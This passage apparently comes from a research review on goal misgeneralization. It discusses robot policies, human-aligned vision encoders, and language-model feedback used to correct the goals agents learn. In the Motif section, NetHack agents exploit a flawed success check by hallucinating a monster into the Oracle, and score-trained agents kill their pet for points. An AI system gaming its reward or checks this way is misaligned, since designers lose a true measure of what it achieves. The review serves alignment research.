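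Starting with a model that understands language better isn't enough to fix the problem. Guo and colleagues asked several models 20 questions about objects, colours and positions in their scenes. PaliGemma answered one correctly, fine-tuned π0.5 answered three, and the newer Qwen3-VL answered 19. Yet a robot policy built on Qwen3-VL chose the right target only 6.3% of the time after objects swapped places. Training it on questions and answers alongside the demonstrations didn't help. A training method that Lian and colleagues designed to make actions more informative about the instruction didn't help either, though it had raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on another benchmark.

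Some of the skill that a policy seems to have lost is movement skill that it still has but doesn't apply. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a way to steer a policy toward a target at each step of action generation, without changing its weights. The target can come from a person's click or a separate vision-language model, and the steering corrected the robot's choice of object. This shows that the policy could reach the right object, but it gives little evidence about whether the policy still understood the object's name, because the target came from outside the policy.

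### Instructions that overcame the training data

The strongest results so far come from π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Ai and colleagues tested it on requests that contradicted its training data. In its demonstrations of clearing a table, rubbish always went in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the researchers asked it to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though they had collected demonstrations only of moving food from the fridge to the microwave. The company's earlier models struggled with both tasks, and π0.7 did significantly better.

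The first request is a good test because a person's ordinary expectations would also lead to the wrong action. Dishes don't belong in the rubbish, so a robot that relied on what things are usually for would fail. This robot followed the instruction despite those familiar cues, as the designer wanted.

π0.7 also followed sequences of three to six instructions with a high success rate in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen. It coped with indirect requests too, such as to pick up the object one would use to eat soup. It was still less reliable on unfamiliar work, with success rates of 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot, compared with often more than 90% on familiar ones. The training data are so large that the researchers can't always be sure which tasks are really new.

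Several parts of the design may have helped. The training method prevents the action expert's errors from altering the vision-language model, which should protect the meanings it learned earlier. The demonstrations also include more detailed descriptions, such as how fast and how well the robot did the task. A separate model, trained on web images and video, can generate a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and π0.7 then moves to match that picture. These pictures were critical to success on the microwave task. They turn an instruction that the policy might misinterpret into a visible goal.

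The variety of the robot data also mattered. When Ai and colleagues retrained the model without the most varied fifth of its robot data, its performance on new short tasks fell substantially. It did significantly better when they removed a random fifth instead. Both versions started from the same pretrained vision-language model, so the difference came from the robot data.

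## Vision models trained to judge similarity as people do

A policy built on a pretrained vision model inherits the model's representation, the internal features it learned from other images. These features affect which new things the policy treats like the ones it trained on, and they often group things differently than a person would. Representational alignment measures how closely a model's similarity judgments match people's. Researchers have found ways to increase it, so they can test whether more human-like features lead to better generalization.

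### Finding the odd one out

In the usual test, a person or model is shown three pictures and picks the one that fits least with the others. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour. With a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both pick the cake.

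A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, *x*, and researchers calculate its choice from these lists. They multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results, which gives the pair's similarity. The two most similar pictures belong together, and the remaining one is the odd one out. The similarities also give a probability for each choice. For pictures *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that *k* is the odd one out is

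$$P(k)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose a model describes each picture with two numbers, one for how mammal-like the subject is and one for how sandy the background is. The fox gets (1, 1), the starfish (0, 2) and the cat (1, 0). The fox and the starfish are then the most similar pair, and the model picks the cat as the odd one out with a probability of 67%. Doubling the first number and halving the second changes the choice to the starfish, with a probability of 95%.

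| Pair | Odd one out | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | Cat | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fox and cat | Starfish | 1 | 4 |
| Starfish and cat | Fox | 0 | 0 |

The model knew everything it needed from the start, but it gave the background too much weight.

A model's score is the share of triplets in which it makes the same choice as a person. Guessing gives 33.3%. Because people disagree with one another, the best achievable score on THINGS, the most widely used collection of judgments, is about 66.7%.

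### How AligNet transfers human judgments

THINGS contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, but only 1,854 pictures. Lampinen and Greff explain that large vision models trained directly on so few pictures soon overfit and lose much of their earlier ability. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with AligNet, a method that passes the human judgments on through a teacher model.

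The teacher was SigLIP-So400m, a model trained to match pictures with text. The researchers froze its weights and trained only a linear transformation of its output, which can stretch, shrink and mix the numbers much as in the example above. A penalty discouraged large changes to the original features. They fitted the transformation to estimated probabilities of people's choices instead of single answers, so the teacher also learned which triplets people found hard. Its agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

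The researchers next sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters by the teacher's features. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher assigned to each choice.

Finally, they trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. With θ for a student's weights and θ₀ for their values before this training, each student minimized

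$$L=\operatorname{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The first term measures the mismatch between the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the second keeps the student close to its original state. Some students were first trained on images with category labels, some on images with captions and some on images alone. The score of one student, a standard image classifier called ViT-B, rose from 34.9% on THINGS, barely better than guessing, to 60.5%.

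The training most changed how the models represented broad categories. Before it, ViT-B represented lizards much like some plants and fruits, because they shared textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it represented lizards more like other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues also collected new judgments from 473 people. On triplets from three very different categories, the student models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. The student models' uncertainty also became more human-like, as they were less certain about triplets that people took longer to judge.

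### How much of the gain came from people

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested the students on ordinary vision tasks by training a simple classifier on each student's frozen features.

In one-shot classification, the classifier is given one labelled example of each category. AligNet improved accuracy on this task in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection. The largest gain the researchers highlight was for DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, whose accuracy at recognizing pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.

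The four BREEDS benchmarks test whether a classifier recognizes new kinds of a familiar thing. It might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognize poodles and German shepherds as dogs. All the students improved on all four. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that vision models tend to misclassify.

These gains may not have come from the human judgments, because the students were also learning from a powerful teacher. In a longer preprint of the study, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure with a teacher that had never seen the judgments. The students still improved nearly as much at one-shot classification. The human-aligned teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage. Most of the one-shot gain therefore came from the teacher's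 existing knowledge and the way the researchers passed it on.

The human judgments may matter more on BREEDS. Even the original teacher model improved there when the researchers trained it on its own human-aligned labels, and some students outperformed it on one of the benchmarks. A model trained from random weights on AligNet labels alone came close to the pretrained students on BREEDS, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only about 27%, compared with 56% for a pretrained model of the same size. BREEDS tests broad categories, so knowing which things belong to the same broad category would plausibly help most there.

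AligNet helped less when the pictures were unusual. On blurred or noisy photographs and on drawings and sculptures, the average gain was under two points, and SigLIP models got slightly worse. AligNet had a negligible or harmful effect on the newer SigLIP2 in such robustness tests.

### Similarity depends on context

AligNet gives each picture a fixed position relative to all the others, but people judge similarity differently depending on what else is in view. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With no other cue, the dog seems like the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. When people saw the same three pictures with a deer, they picked the canoe as the odd one out, because the deer drew their attention to the animals.

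Their method lets a fourth picture, *c*, change how much each feature counts. The similarity between pictures *i* and *j* becomes

$$s_{ij\mid c}=x_i^{\top}A_c\,x_j$$

where a small network computes the table of weights *A*_c from the context picture. With the deer as context, for instance, the table gives more weight to features that animals share and less to features that vehicles share. This improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version that ignored the context. It also helped models that had already been through AligNet, so matching people's average judgments had left out something that people do.

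Born and colleagues suggest extending the method to a person's goals, which also affect what looks similar to them. Someone who wants to cross a lake would group the canoe with a ferry, whatever other pictures were on the screen. This is difficult to apply to an agent whose goal is ambiguous, because the right way to weigh features depends on the goal the agent has yet to work out.

### Why very unhuman models can also learn quickly

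Before AligNet, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* whether good generalization requires human-like representations. They treat learning as communication over a noisy channel.

Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. Alice helps Bob place it among objects they both know by answering questions such as "Is it more like the cup or the shoe?" If they judge similarity in the same way, each answer gives Bob one bit of information. Suppose instead that any given answer has a probability ε of being wrong by Bob's standards. Information theory then gives the useful content of each answer as

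$$C=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

and Bob needs at least 1/*C* times as many answers. With ε at 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many, and with ε at 0.3 it is 8.4 times. At 0.5 the answers are as good as coin tosses and Bob learns nothing. But at 0.9 Bob again needs only 1.9 times as many, because someone who is wrong nine times out of ten is very informative once Bob knows to reverse the answers. The argument therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with fast learning at both extremes of alignment and slow learning in the middle.

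To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments by about 1,200 people. The most aligned models learned new categories best from between 1 and 80 examples each, but the least aligned models did better than those in the middle. The same order appeared on collections of unusual pictures:

| Average accuracy of five models | ImageNet-A | Paintings, toys and statues | Sketches |
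|---|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with people | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Closest to average alignment | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Least aligned with people | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is often sufficient for learning from few examples and for robustness, but not necessary. The most aligned models did best in every experiment, but models that grouped pictures very differently from people also did well. "Often" is a fair qualification, since alignment predicted only about 20% of the variation in one-shot learning. It predicted less when the task moved from colour photographs of objects to grey pictures of clothes, and less still with handwritten digits.

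The theory and the data match less closely than their shared U shape suggests. The theory puts the bottom of the curve where agreement with people is at chance, but the experiment put it at the average alignment of the 491 models, which may be a different point. Something other than low alignment may also explain why some of the least human-like models learned well. All the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, which could reflect how they were trained. They still show that a model can learn this way without judging similarity as people do.

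AligNet adds to this evidence because it changes a model's alignment directly, whereas the comparison of 491 models is correlational. But in both studies the learner could tell from a labelled example which category it had to recognize. Neither study involved an agent that had to decide what to aim for.

### Whether better features produce better goals

A simplified agent shows how an encoder, the part of a vision system that turns an image into features, could affect the choice of goal. Suppose that the encoder is frozen and turns the training goal into the list *x*. The agent learns a list of weights, *w*, starting from zero, and values an object at *w* · *x*. Each training step can only add some multiple of *x* to *w*, so training ends with *w* = *bx* for some positive number *b*. The agent then values a new object *x*′ at

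$$w\cdot x'=b\,(x\cdot x')$$

which is *b* times the similarity used in the odd-one-out task. An agent trained on the yellow line would prefer a red line to a yellow gem if its encoder rated the red line as more similar to the yellow one. Brown and Young's model of maze agents has the same form, with a fitted table of colours and shapes in place of an encoder.

If this is roughly right, a human-aligned encoder would lead the agent to whichever object people find more similar to the training goal. That would support the weaker claim about human-like priors, as long as designers usually want the things that people find similar. But if people group the two lines together, the encoder would give the wrong result for a designer who meant yellow things, just as a fixed shape bias would.

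The same reasoning is less encouraging for CoinRun. The coin and the end wall are both in view whenever the agent gets the reward, so *w* picks up the features of both. The agent's behavior when the two are apart depends on how strongly the encoder represents each one, which judgments about which objects are alike don't determine. An agent can also learn to press the right arrow key without using the picture.

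This is only a rough guide, because real agents have several layers after the encoder and see whole scenes instead of single objects. But it does suggest something specific to look for in reinforcement learning experiments.

### Pretrained vision in reinforcement learning

Studies of pretrained encoders in reinforcement learning have mostly tested whether agents learn faster and cope with scenes that look different. In the largest such study, *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 encoders and more than 10,000 policies for a simulated robot. Each encoder had learned to compress a picture into a short list of numbers from which it could redraw the scene. Many of the agents were surprisingly robust to realistic changes, and some of the tests moved them from the simulator to a real robot. How well an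 encoder generalized on a simple test task reliably predicted how well the agents built on it generalized.

The encoders in that study were not trained on human judgments. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2023) describes the research as partly about disentangled representations, which store each property that varies in a scene separately. Separating the properties does not determine which of them should matter to the agent.

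Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* that their encoder let agents learn several control tasks from images with almost as little practice as agents that receive the exact state of the simulation.

*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that pretrained encoders did not help model-based agents, which learn to predict how a scene and its rewards will change and use those predictions to choose actions. The study covered ten tasks, including robot manipulation and finding objects in a set of rooms. The researchers gave two kinds of agent a range of frozen encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, and compared them with agents that learned to process images from scratch. They trained the agents on 80% of the possible variations in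 properties such as colour, size and position, and tested them on the other 20%.

The agents that learned from scratch needed no more practice than the others and usually did better on the unseen variations. Even encoders trained on pictures from the tasks gave no advantage. One likely reason is that agents with frozen encoders predicted rewards less accurately. A frozen encoder may discard details that matter for the reward, and the agent cannot recover them.

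Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replied that those tests were too mild, because an agent that has practised with 80% of the colours has already learned that colours vary. They instead changed things that had stayed constant throughout training. A robot arm that had always worked on light wood had to pick up objects from a dark table, and a simulated car that had only driven in clear, mostly sunny weather had to drive in fog, rain and darkness.

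Under the most severe changes, agents with pretrained encoders did much better than agents trained from scratch. Retraining only the last quarter of the encoder's layers gave the best average results, because it let the encoder adapt to the task without losing too much of what it gained from pretraining. Pretraining didn't make the agents learn faster. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the experiments covered two environments, with three training runs per setting.

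The two results are consistent if pretraining substitutes for variety missing from the agent's training. When colours vary in training, the agent can learn from its own experience to ignore them, so a pretrained encoder helps little. When the weather never varies, only an encoder pretrained on other weather can help. A good prior makes up for missing separating examples in much the same way, but here the variety is in how things look, not in what the agent should do about them.

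### Changed appearance and changed goals

All of these experiments changed only the scene and kept the goal the same. In the 2024 comparison's cube-stacking task, the researchers varied the shades and sizes of the cubes, but the robot still had to put a red one on a green one. The car in the fog still had to drive as far as possible without a collision. Neither test included a proxy goal that had earned the same reward in training but called for different actions in the changed scene.

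An agent that crashes in the fog has suffered a capability failure. The studies by Träuble, Jones and their colleagues show that pretrained features can prevent some capability failures, but they don't show that such features make an agent more likely to choose the intended goal. Pretrained features might make goal misgeneralization more common, because an agent has to stay competent in a new situation to pursue the wrong goal there. If a CoinRun agent has learned the wrong goal, a robust encoder would let it run past the coin against any background instead of getting lost when the background changes.

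Experiments with language-following robots come closest to testing goals, because policies such as π0.5 start from a pretrained vision-language model and often still go to the wrong object. But those experiments varied the robot data and instructions along with the encoder, or didn't vary the encoder at all. When Guo and colleagues switched to a much better vision-language model, their policy still rarely chose the right target after objects swapped places.

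### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared a pretrained or human-aligned encoder with an ordinary one on a standard goal misgeneralization test, such as CoinRun or the maze with the line and the gem. The experiment wouldn't be hard to run, because Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their aligned models, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek have built a test of colour against shape.

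The experiment would need four groups of agents with the same rewards, mazes and policy network. One group would train its vision encoder from scratch. The others would use the same pretrained encoder in three versions: unchanged, trained with AligNet, and trained by the same procedure but with a teacher not trained on human judgments. The comparison between the last two matters most, because without it any improvement might come from the teacher's general knowledge, as most of the one-shot gains did.

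Each group should contain about 100 agents, since the random seed alone can reverse an agent's preference. After training on a yellow line, each agent would choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and then between the same shapes in other colours, in case the result depends on how the encoder handles one particular colour. Mazes with a single object would measure competence separately. The objects would have to be large enough for an encoder trained on photographs to recognize. Even then, simple shapes may be too unlike photographs for the encoder's alignment to carry over, as the weaker results for handwritten digits suggest.

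People would answer odd-one-out questions about the same objects. If the simplified argument above is right, their answers should predict which object the agents with the human-aligned encoder prefer.

The researchers would also have to decide in advance which goal the designer intended, and include tasks in which it was colour. If the aligned agents just chose the line more often than the control agents, they would have the same strengths and weaknesses as agents with a fixed shape bias. A more useful measure might be how many separating examples each group needs before it reliably pursues the intended goal. If the aligned agents needed fewer examples than the controls when the goal was shape, and about as many when it was colour, that would be good evidence for the weaker claim. If they needed fewer for shape but correspondingly more for colour, the encoder would have helped designers who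 wanted shape and hindered those who wanted colour by about as much.

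## Using a language model's judgment to correct a learned goal

A pretrained model can also influence an agent by judging its behaviour during training, in which case the agent's own features don't have to resemble a person's. A language model's training text implies that a mouse in a maze is probably there for the cheese, so the model's judgments might turn an agent towards the cheese even when the training reward fits another goal equally well.

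### GPT-4 as a judge of maze runs

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) tests this in the mouse-and-cheese maze that Langosco and colleagues built to produce goal misgeneralization. During training, the cheese was in a region around the top right corner. The region's size ranged from 1, where the cheese was always in the corner itself, to 10. At test, the cheese could be anywhere.

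After the agent had completed 50 million steps of ordinary training, the researchers gave GPT-4 examples of its runs, written as grids of numbers and lists of coordinates, and asked how the agent might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the training mazes didn't distinguish the cheese from its location.

The researchers then put the agent in new mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and recorded 158 runs. The agent reached the cheese within 50 steps in 46% of them. GPT-4 picked the better run in each of 1,800 pairs of these runs. It favoured the run it was shown second in 56% of pairs, so the researchers asked it about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

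From these preferences they trained a reward model, a network that gives each step of a run a number. If the steps of two runs add up to *S*₁ and *S*₂, the model predicts that GPT-4 prefers the first with probability

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}$$

so totals of 2 and 0 give a probability of 88%. On held-out pairs, the reward model agreed with GPT-4 at least 95% of the time when it favoured one run, but it missed nearly half of GPT-4's clear preferences.

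For the last 25 million steps, the agent went back to its original training mazes with a new reward,

$$R'=\lambda R_{\text{GPT}}+(1-\lambda)R$$

where *R*_GPT is the learned reward and *R* the ordinary one. With λ at 1, agents did better at test than agents trained only on the ordinary reward at seven region sizes: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The largest gain came at size 4, and there was none at size 1. When the cheese is always in the corner, every run to one is a run to the other, so no reward can treat them differently. In large regions the ordinary reward already teaches the agent to look for the cheese, which leaves less to correct.

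With λ at 0.5, agents in regions smaller than 4 did no better than with the ordinary reward. Suppose the learned reward deducts 1 point from a run that visits the corner before the cheese, and the cheese is worth 10. At λ = 0.5, the detour still earns 4.5 points, and a direct run earns 5. At λ = 1, the agent learns only from the deduction.

The paper describes one agent trained each way and doesn't mention repeating the training with other random seeds. Seven gains and no losses are unlikely to be luck, but the peak at size 4 could be.

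### A stated goal and more varied mazes

Nait El Barj and Sautory stated the mouse's goal in their prompt, so GPT-4 didn't have to infer it. When they asked it to compare runs, they wrote that "the goal is that the agent gets to the cheese", and then reminded it of this. Their key to the number grids also labelled the cheese's square as the goal.

A short program could have made the same comparisons without error by checking whether each run reached the cheese. Shown 100 runs, half of them successful, GPT-4 judged 77 correctly, where guessing would get about 50. It could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, all of them needing three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory find this encouraging because it suggests that a model can supervise a task it can't do. A newer model would probably judge better, but it would still be judging runs against a goal that a person gave it.

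The 80% figure is better evidence of human-like judgment, because GPT-4 had to identify the ambiguity itself. But the researchers helped by asking directly how the goal might fail to generalize. The answer they print lists eight possible problems, including moving walls, larger mazes, fake cheeses and, second on the list, a changed cheese location. The researchers also chose that problem from the list, knowing that the maze had that flaw.

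It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the varied mazes. Mazes with the cheese away from the corner are separating examples, and GPT-4's preferences between runs in them gave the reward model evidence of which goal was right. Two controls would help answer this. One would have a program label the same 158 runs, which would probably work at least as well as GPT-4 did. The other would have GPT-4 compare runs from the original mazes, which would probably fail when the region is small, because nearly every successful run in those mazes also goes to the corner.

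The method makes most sense when a designer can describe a goal in words but has no program to compute its reward in every new situation, which is often the case. Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed they were in this position, although a program could have computed the reward in their maze.

### Choosing which experiences to replay

Many agents store their experiences in a replay buffer and learn from each one several times. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* uses a small vision-language model to choose which experiences the agent learns from most often. In its grid games, the model processes 32-frame clips and answers the question "Does this clip contain a clear instance of goal satisfaction anywhere in it?" The question doesn't say what the goal is or name any object.

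Each experience *i* then gets the priority

$$p_i\,|\delta_i|$$

where *p*ᵢ is 1 if the model saw success in the clip and 0 if it didn't, and δᵢ is the error in the agent's prediction of future reward. Over the first half of training, the share of examples chosen by priority rises from zero to half. The rest come from the whole buffer at random.

In the grid game, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square, and it gets a reward only for the last step. On the largest grid, agents' best success rates averaged 92% over two learning algorithms. Random replay reached 24%, and ranking by prediction error alone reached 48%.

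To test whether the vision-language model was using its knowledge of keys and doors, the researchers redrew the sprites, as in the experiments with human players. They changed only the frames shown to the model. The agent received the grid's contents as symbols, so its observations, actions and rewards stayed the same. Swapping sprites, such as drawing keys as lava and doors as boxes, slowed learning and made the results less consistent. Replacing the sprites with abstract patterns had the same effects, and the agent then performed only as well as it did with ranking by prediction error alone.

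This is clean evidence that a semantic prior helped. The model's mistakes also support this. It wrongly reported success in 185 of 2,000 clips, and in 137 of those 185 the agent had picked up the key or opened the door. People who played the key-and-door game also treated the key as a step towards winning before they had received any reward.

But the prior changed how fast the agent learned, and the goal was unambiguous because only reaching the goal square earned the reward. The method would also do little to pick out examples that separate the intended goal from a proxy. In CoinRun, collecting a coin at the end of a level looks as much like success as collecting one halfway through.

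Because the language model doesn't alter the reward, its errors do limited damage. The agents still succeeded 100% of the time when the researchers replaced a quarter of the model's positive labels with wrong ones, but only 40% of the time when they replaced half.

### Adding preferences to the reward in NetHack

A language model has more influence over what an agent aims for when its preferences become part of the reward. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, did this in NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster. The game often describes events in short messages, such as "The door opens." Llama 2, a language model, compared 500,000 pairs of these messages, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. The agent's reward was then

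$$r=\alpha_1 r_{\text{Llama}}+\alpha_2 r_{\text{game}}$$

with the two α's setting the weight of each part.

Surprisingly, training on the language model's reward alone produced a higher game score than training on the score itself. Agents can also earn points by killing their pet, which most players wouldn't do. Agents trained on the score killed the pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Llama 2's preferences, though with wide variation between runs.

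The problem arose in a task that rewards agents for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With both rewards, agents completed the task about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. They had learned to survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appeared, then kill it and eat its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. The agents then stayed near a monster without attacking it until it looked like the Oracle, and the software counted the task as done.

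Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone produce unwanted behaviour together. The evidence that each reward is acceptable alone is uneven. Agents trained only on the game's reward never found the trick, but they made no real progress on the task, so they may have lacked the skill to find it. The evidence for Llama 2's reward comes mostly from other tasks, where it produced good behaviour.

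The underlying fault was a misspecified reward, because the software accepted a hallucinated Oracle as the real one. When the researchers counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, agents with both rewards still found the Oracle, though less often. The language model's common sense had made the agents competent enough to exploit a flaw that weaker agents never reached.

The trick also disappeared when the researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2. The new prompt had nearly the same meaning, but it called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the model to comment on uncertainty. Agents trained on the resulting preferences went down into the dungeon to look for the Oracle. Nobody could have predicted from the two prompts which one would lead agents to the hallucinogen, so a designer who relies on this kind of prior still has to test the trained agent.

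*Motif* also separates what the language model already knew from what the researchers told it. Their usual prompt included a hint to prefer agents that raise the score by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. Without the hint, agents trained only on Llama 2's preferences still scored well, and adding it improved their scores significantly. A prompt asking for gold increased the gold collected by 106%, and one asking for combat increased kills by 150%. Even the prompt without hints named NetHack, so some of the model's prior was knowledge of this particular game, which people have written about at length.

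### Keeping two goals open on CoinRun

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which Armstrong and colleagues tested on CoinRun, uses no language model. It looks for different reward functions that all fit the training data, instead of learning only one goal.

The agent first trains on ordinary levels with the coin at the right end. It then explores 50 new levels with moved coins, where it gets no reward, and saves images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximizes the average of the two. Alternatively, a person looks at one typical image for each candidate and picks the correct reward. The agent then trains for 100,000 steps in the new levels on its own estimate of the chosen reward.

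| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the crude policy |
|---|---|---|
| Crude policy of moving right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, averaging both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Extra practice can't explain much of this, since 100,000 steps are only 0.05% of the standard agent's 200 million. In the level where the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever, the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

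The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward, so it's hard to tell how many misses were deaths on the way and how many came from a poor estimate of the reward. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrives at exactly two candidates, one of which is correct. With a third candidate, such as "touch anything round and yellow", one choice between two images might not be enough.

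### Training on the levels where the agent loses most

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also do without a better prior, and their method doesn't need a list of candidate goals. It relies on regret, the shortfall from the best possible score. Ordinary training maximizes the average score, whereas minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

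Here *V*(π; θ) is the expected score of policy π on level θ.

An agent that always runs to the corner loses little reward on average if the cheese is rarely anywhere else. But if the cheese is worth 1 point, the agent's regret is 1 on each maze where the cheese is somewhere else. An adversary that chooses mazes to maximize regret would keep choosing those mazes until the agent learned to go to the cheese.

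Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mixture of the available levels, including one of only separating levels. Real training only approximates this. The practical methods store levels on which the agent currently has high regret and train on them more often. ACCEL, the more advanced method, also adds edited copies of those levels.

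In the maze with cheese usually in the corner, where ordinary training needed about 10% separating levels, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly with 1%. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best score for each level, it coped in all three of their grid worlds with as few as one separating level in 100,000. If its edits could create separating levels, by moving the cheese for instance, it could succeed even when the original training set had none. (The researchers measured average return and not the share of levels solved, so these results don't translate into percentages like those for CoinRun.)

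The method failed where it misjudged regret. In a world with keys and chests, the intended goal is to open chests, and the proxy is to gather more keys than the chests require. ACCEL didn't have the exact best score for each level, so it used the highest score any agent had achieved there as an estimate. Agents seldom do well by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimates were too low. This made the levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy look unimportant, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

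The guarantee also depends on the reward being correct in the separating levels. A designer who never considered what should happen when the cheese is away from the corner may have written a reward that is wrong there, and minimax regret would then train the agent heavily on that wrong reward.

### Prior, stated goal or better data

The three methods tested on goal misgeneralization all use situations in which the intended goal and the proxy require different behavior. They differ mainly in where they get information about the intended goal.

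| Method | Situations it needs | What identifies the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's comparisons | 158 runs in mazes with the cheese anywhere | The researchers' written statement |
| ACE | 50 unlabelled levels with moved coins | A person's choice between two images |
| Minimax regret | A level generator that can produce separating levels | The true reward |

In the maze, GPT-4 therefore mainly turned a stated goal into a reward, using better data than the agent had trained on. The replay experiment and *Motif* without hints give clearer evidence for a human-like prior. In both, the prior made agents learn faster or play better, but neither tested whether it made them choose an intended goal over a proxy that had earned the same reward.

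A fairer test of the prior would hide the goal from the language model. Researchers could show the model CoinRun levels in which one agent collects a coin halfway through and another runs past it to the end, then use the model to judge which agent did better. The model would probably pick the agent that took the coin, as most people would, whether or not the designer had meant the coin as the goal.

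GPT-4's diagnosis may be more useful than its comparisons. Someone has to decide that ACCEL's edits can move the cheese, and a language model could suggest what to vary. The model would mostly suggest ambiguities that people can think of, though. Some of the maze agents trained on yellow lines depended on a single colour channel of the image, which hardly anyone would have thought to suggest. A regret-based search could find such a proxy even if nobody had described it, provided that the generator varies the colours and the reward is correct when it does.

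## Whether people expect the errors that remain

Agents made mistakes even after the best of these corrections. People usually decide where to trust an agent by generalizing from what they have seen it do, so the kind of error matters as well as the rate. If a delivery robot fails only on stairs, its owner soon stops sending it upstairs, but if it fails just as often in places with nothing obvious in common, the owner has to check every delivery.

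*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that predictability should be the main concern, ahead of reliability. It compares an AI system to a high jumper. Knowing the athlete can clear two metres is more useful for predicting the next jump than knowing they have cleared 85% of their attempts.

### How people generalize from one answer to another

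In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this way of forming beliefs the human generalization function. It takes a question and a model's answer to it, and returns how likely a person thinks the model is to answer another question correctly.

In their example, one model can do all arithmetic and nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics. If the user then asks equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of the answers will be wrong. The first model makes no mistakes because the user trusts it only with arithmetic. The second model still gives twice as many correct answers, so which one serves the user better depends on how much harm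 a wrong answer does.

Vafa and colleagues measured people's real beliefs by asking them how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showing them its answer to a different question, and letting them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, so the researchers used an algorithm to find pairs for which people would.

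BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict when people's beliefs would change. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, it would rank them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

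The researchers then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. If *b* is the believed chance that the model is right, and *y* is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, each question contributes

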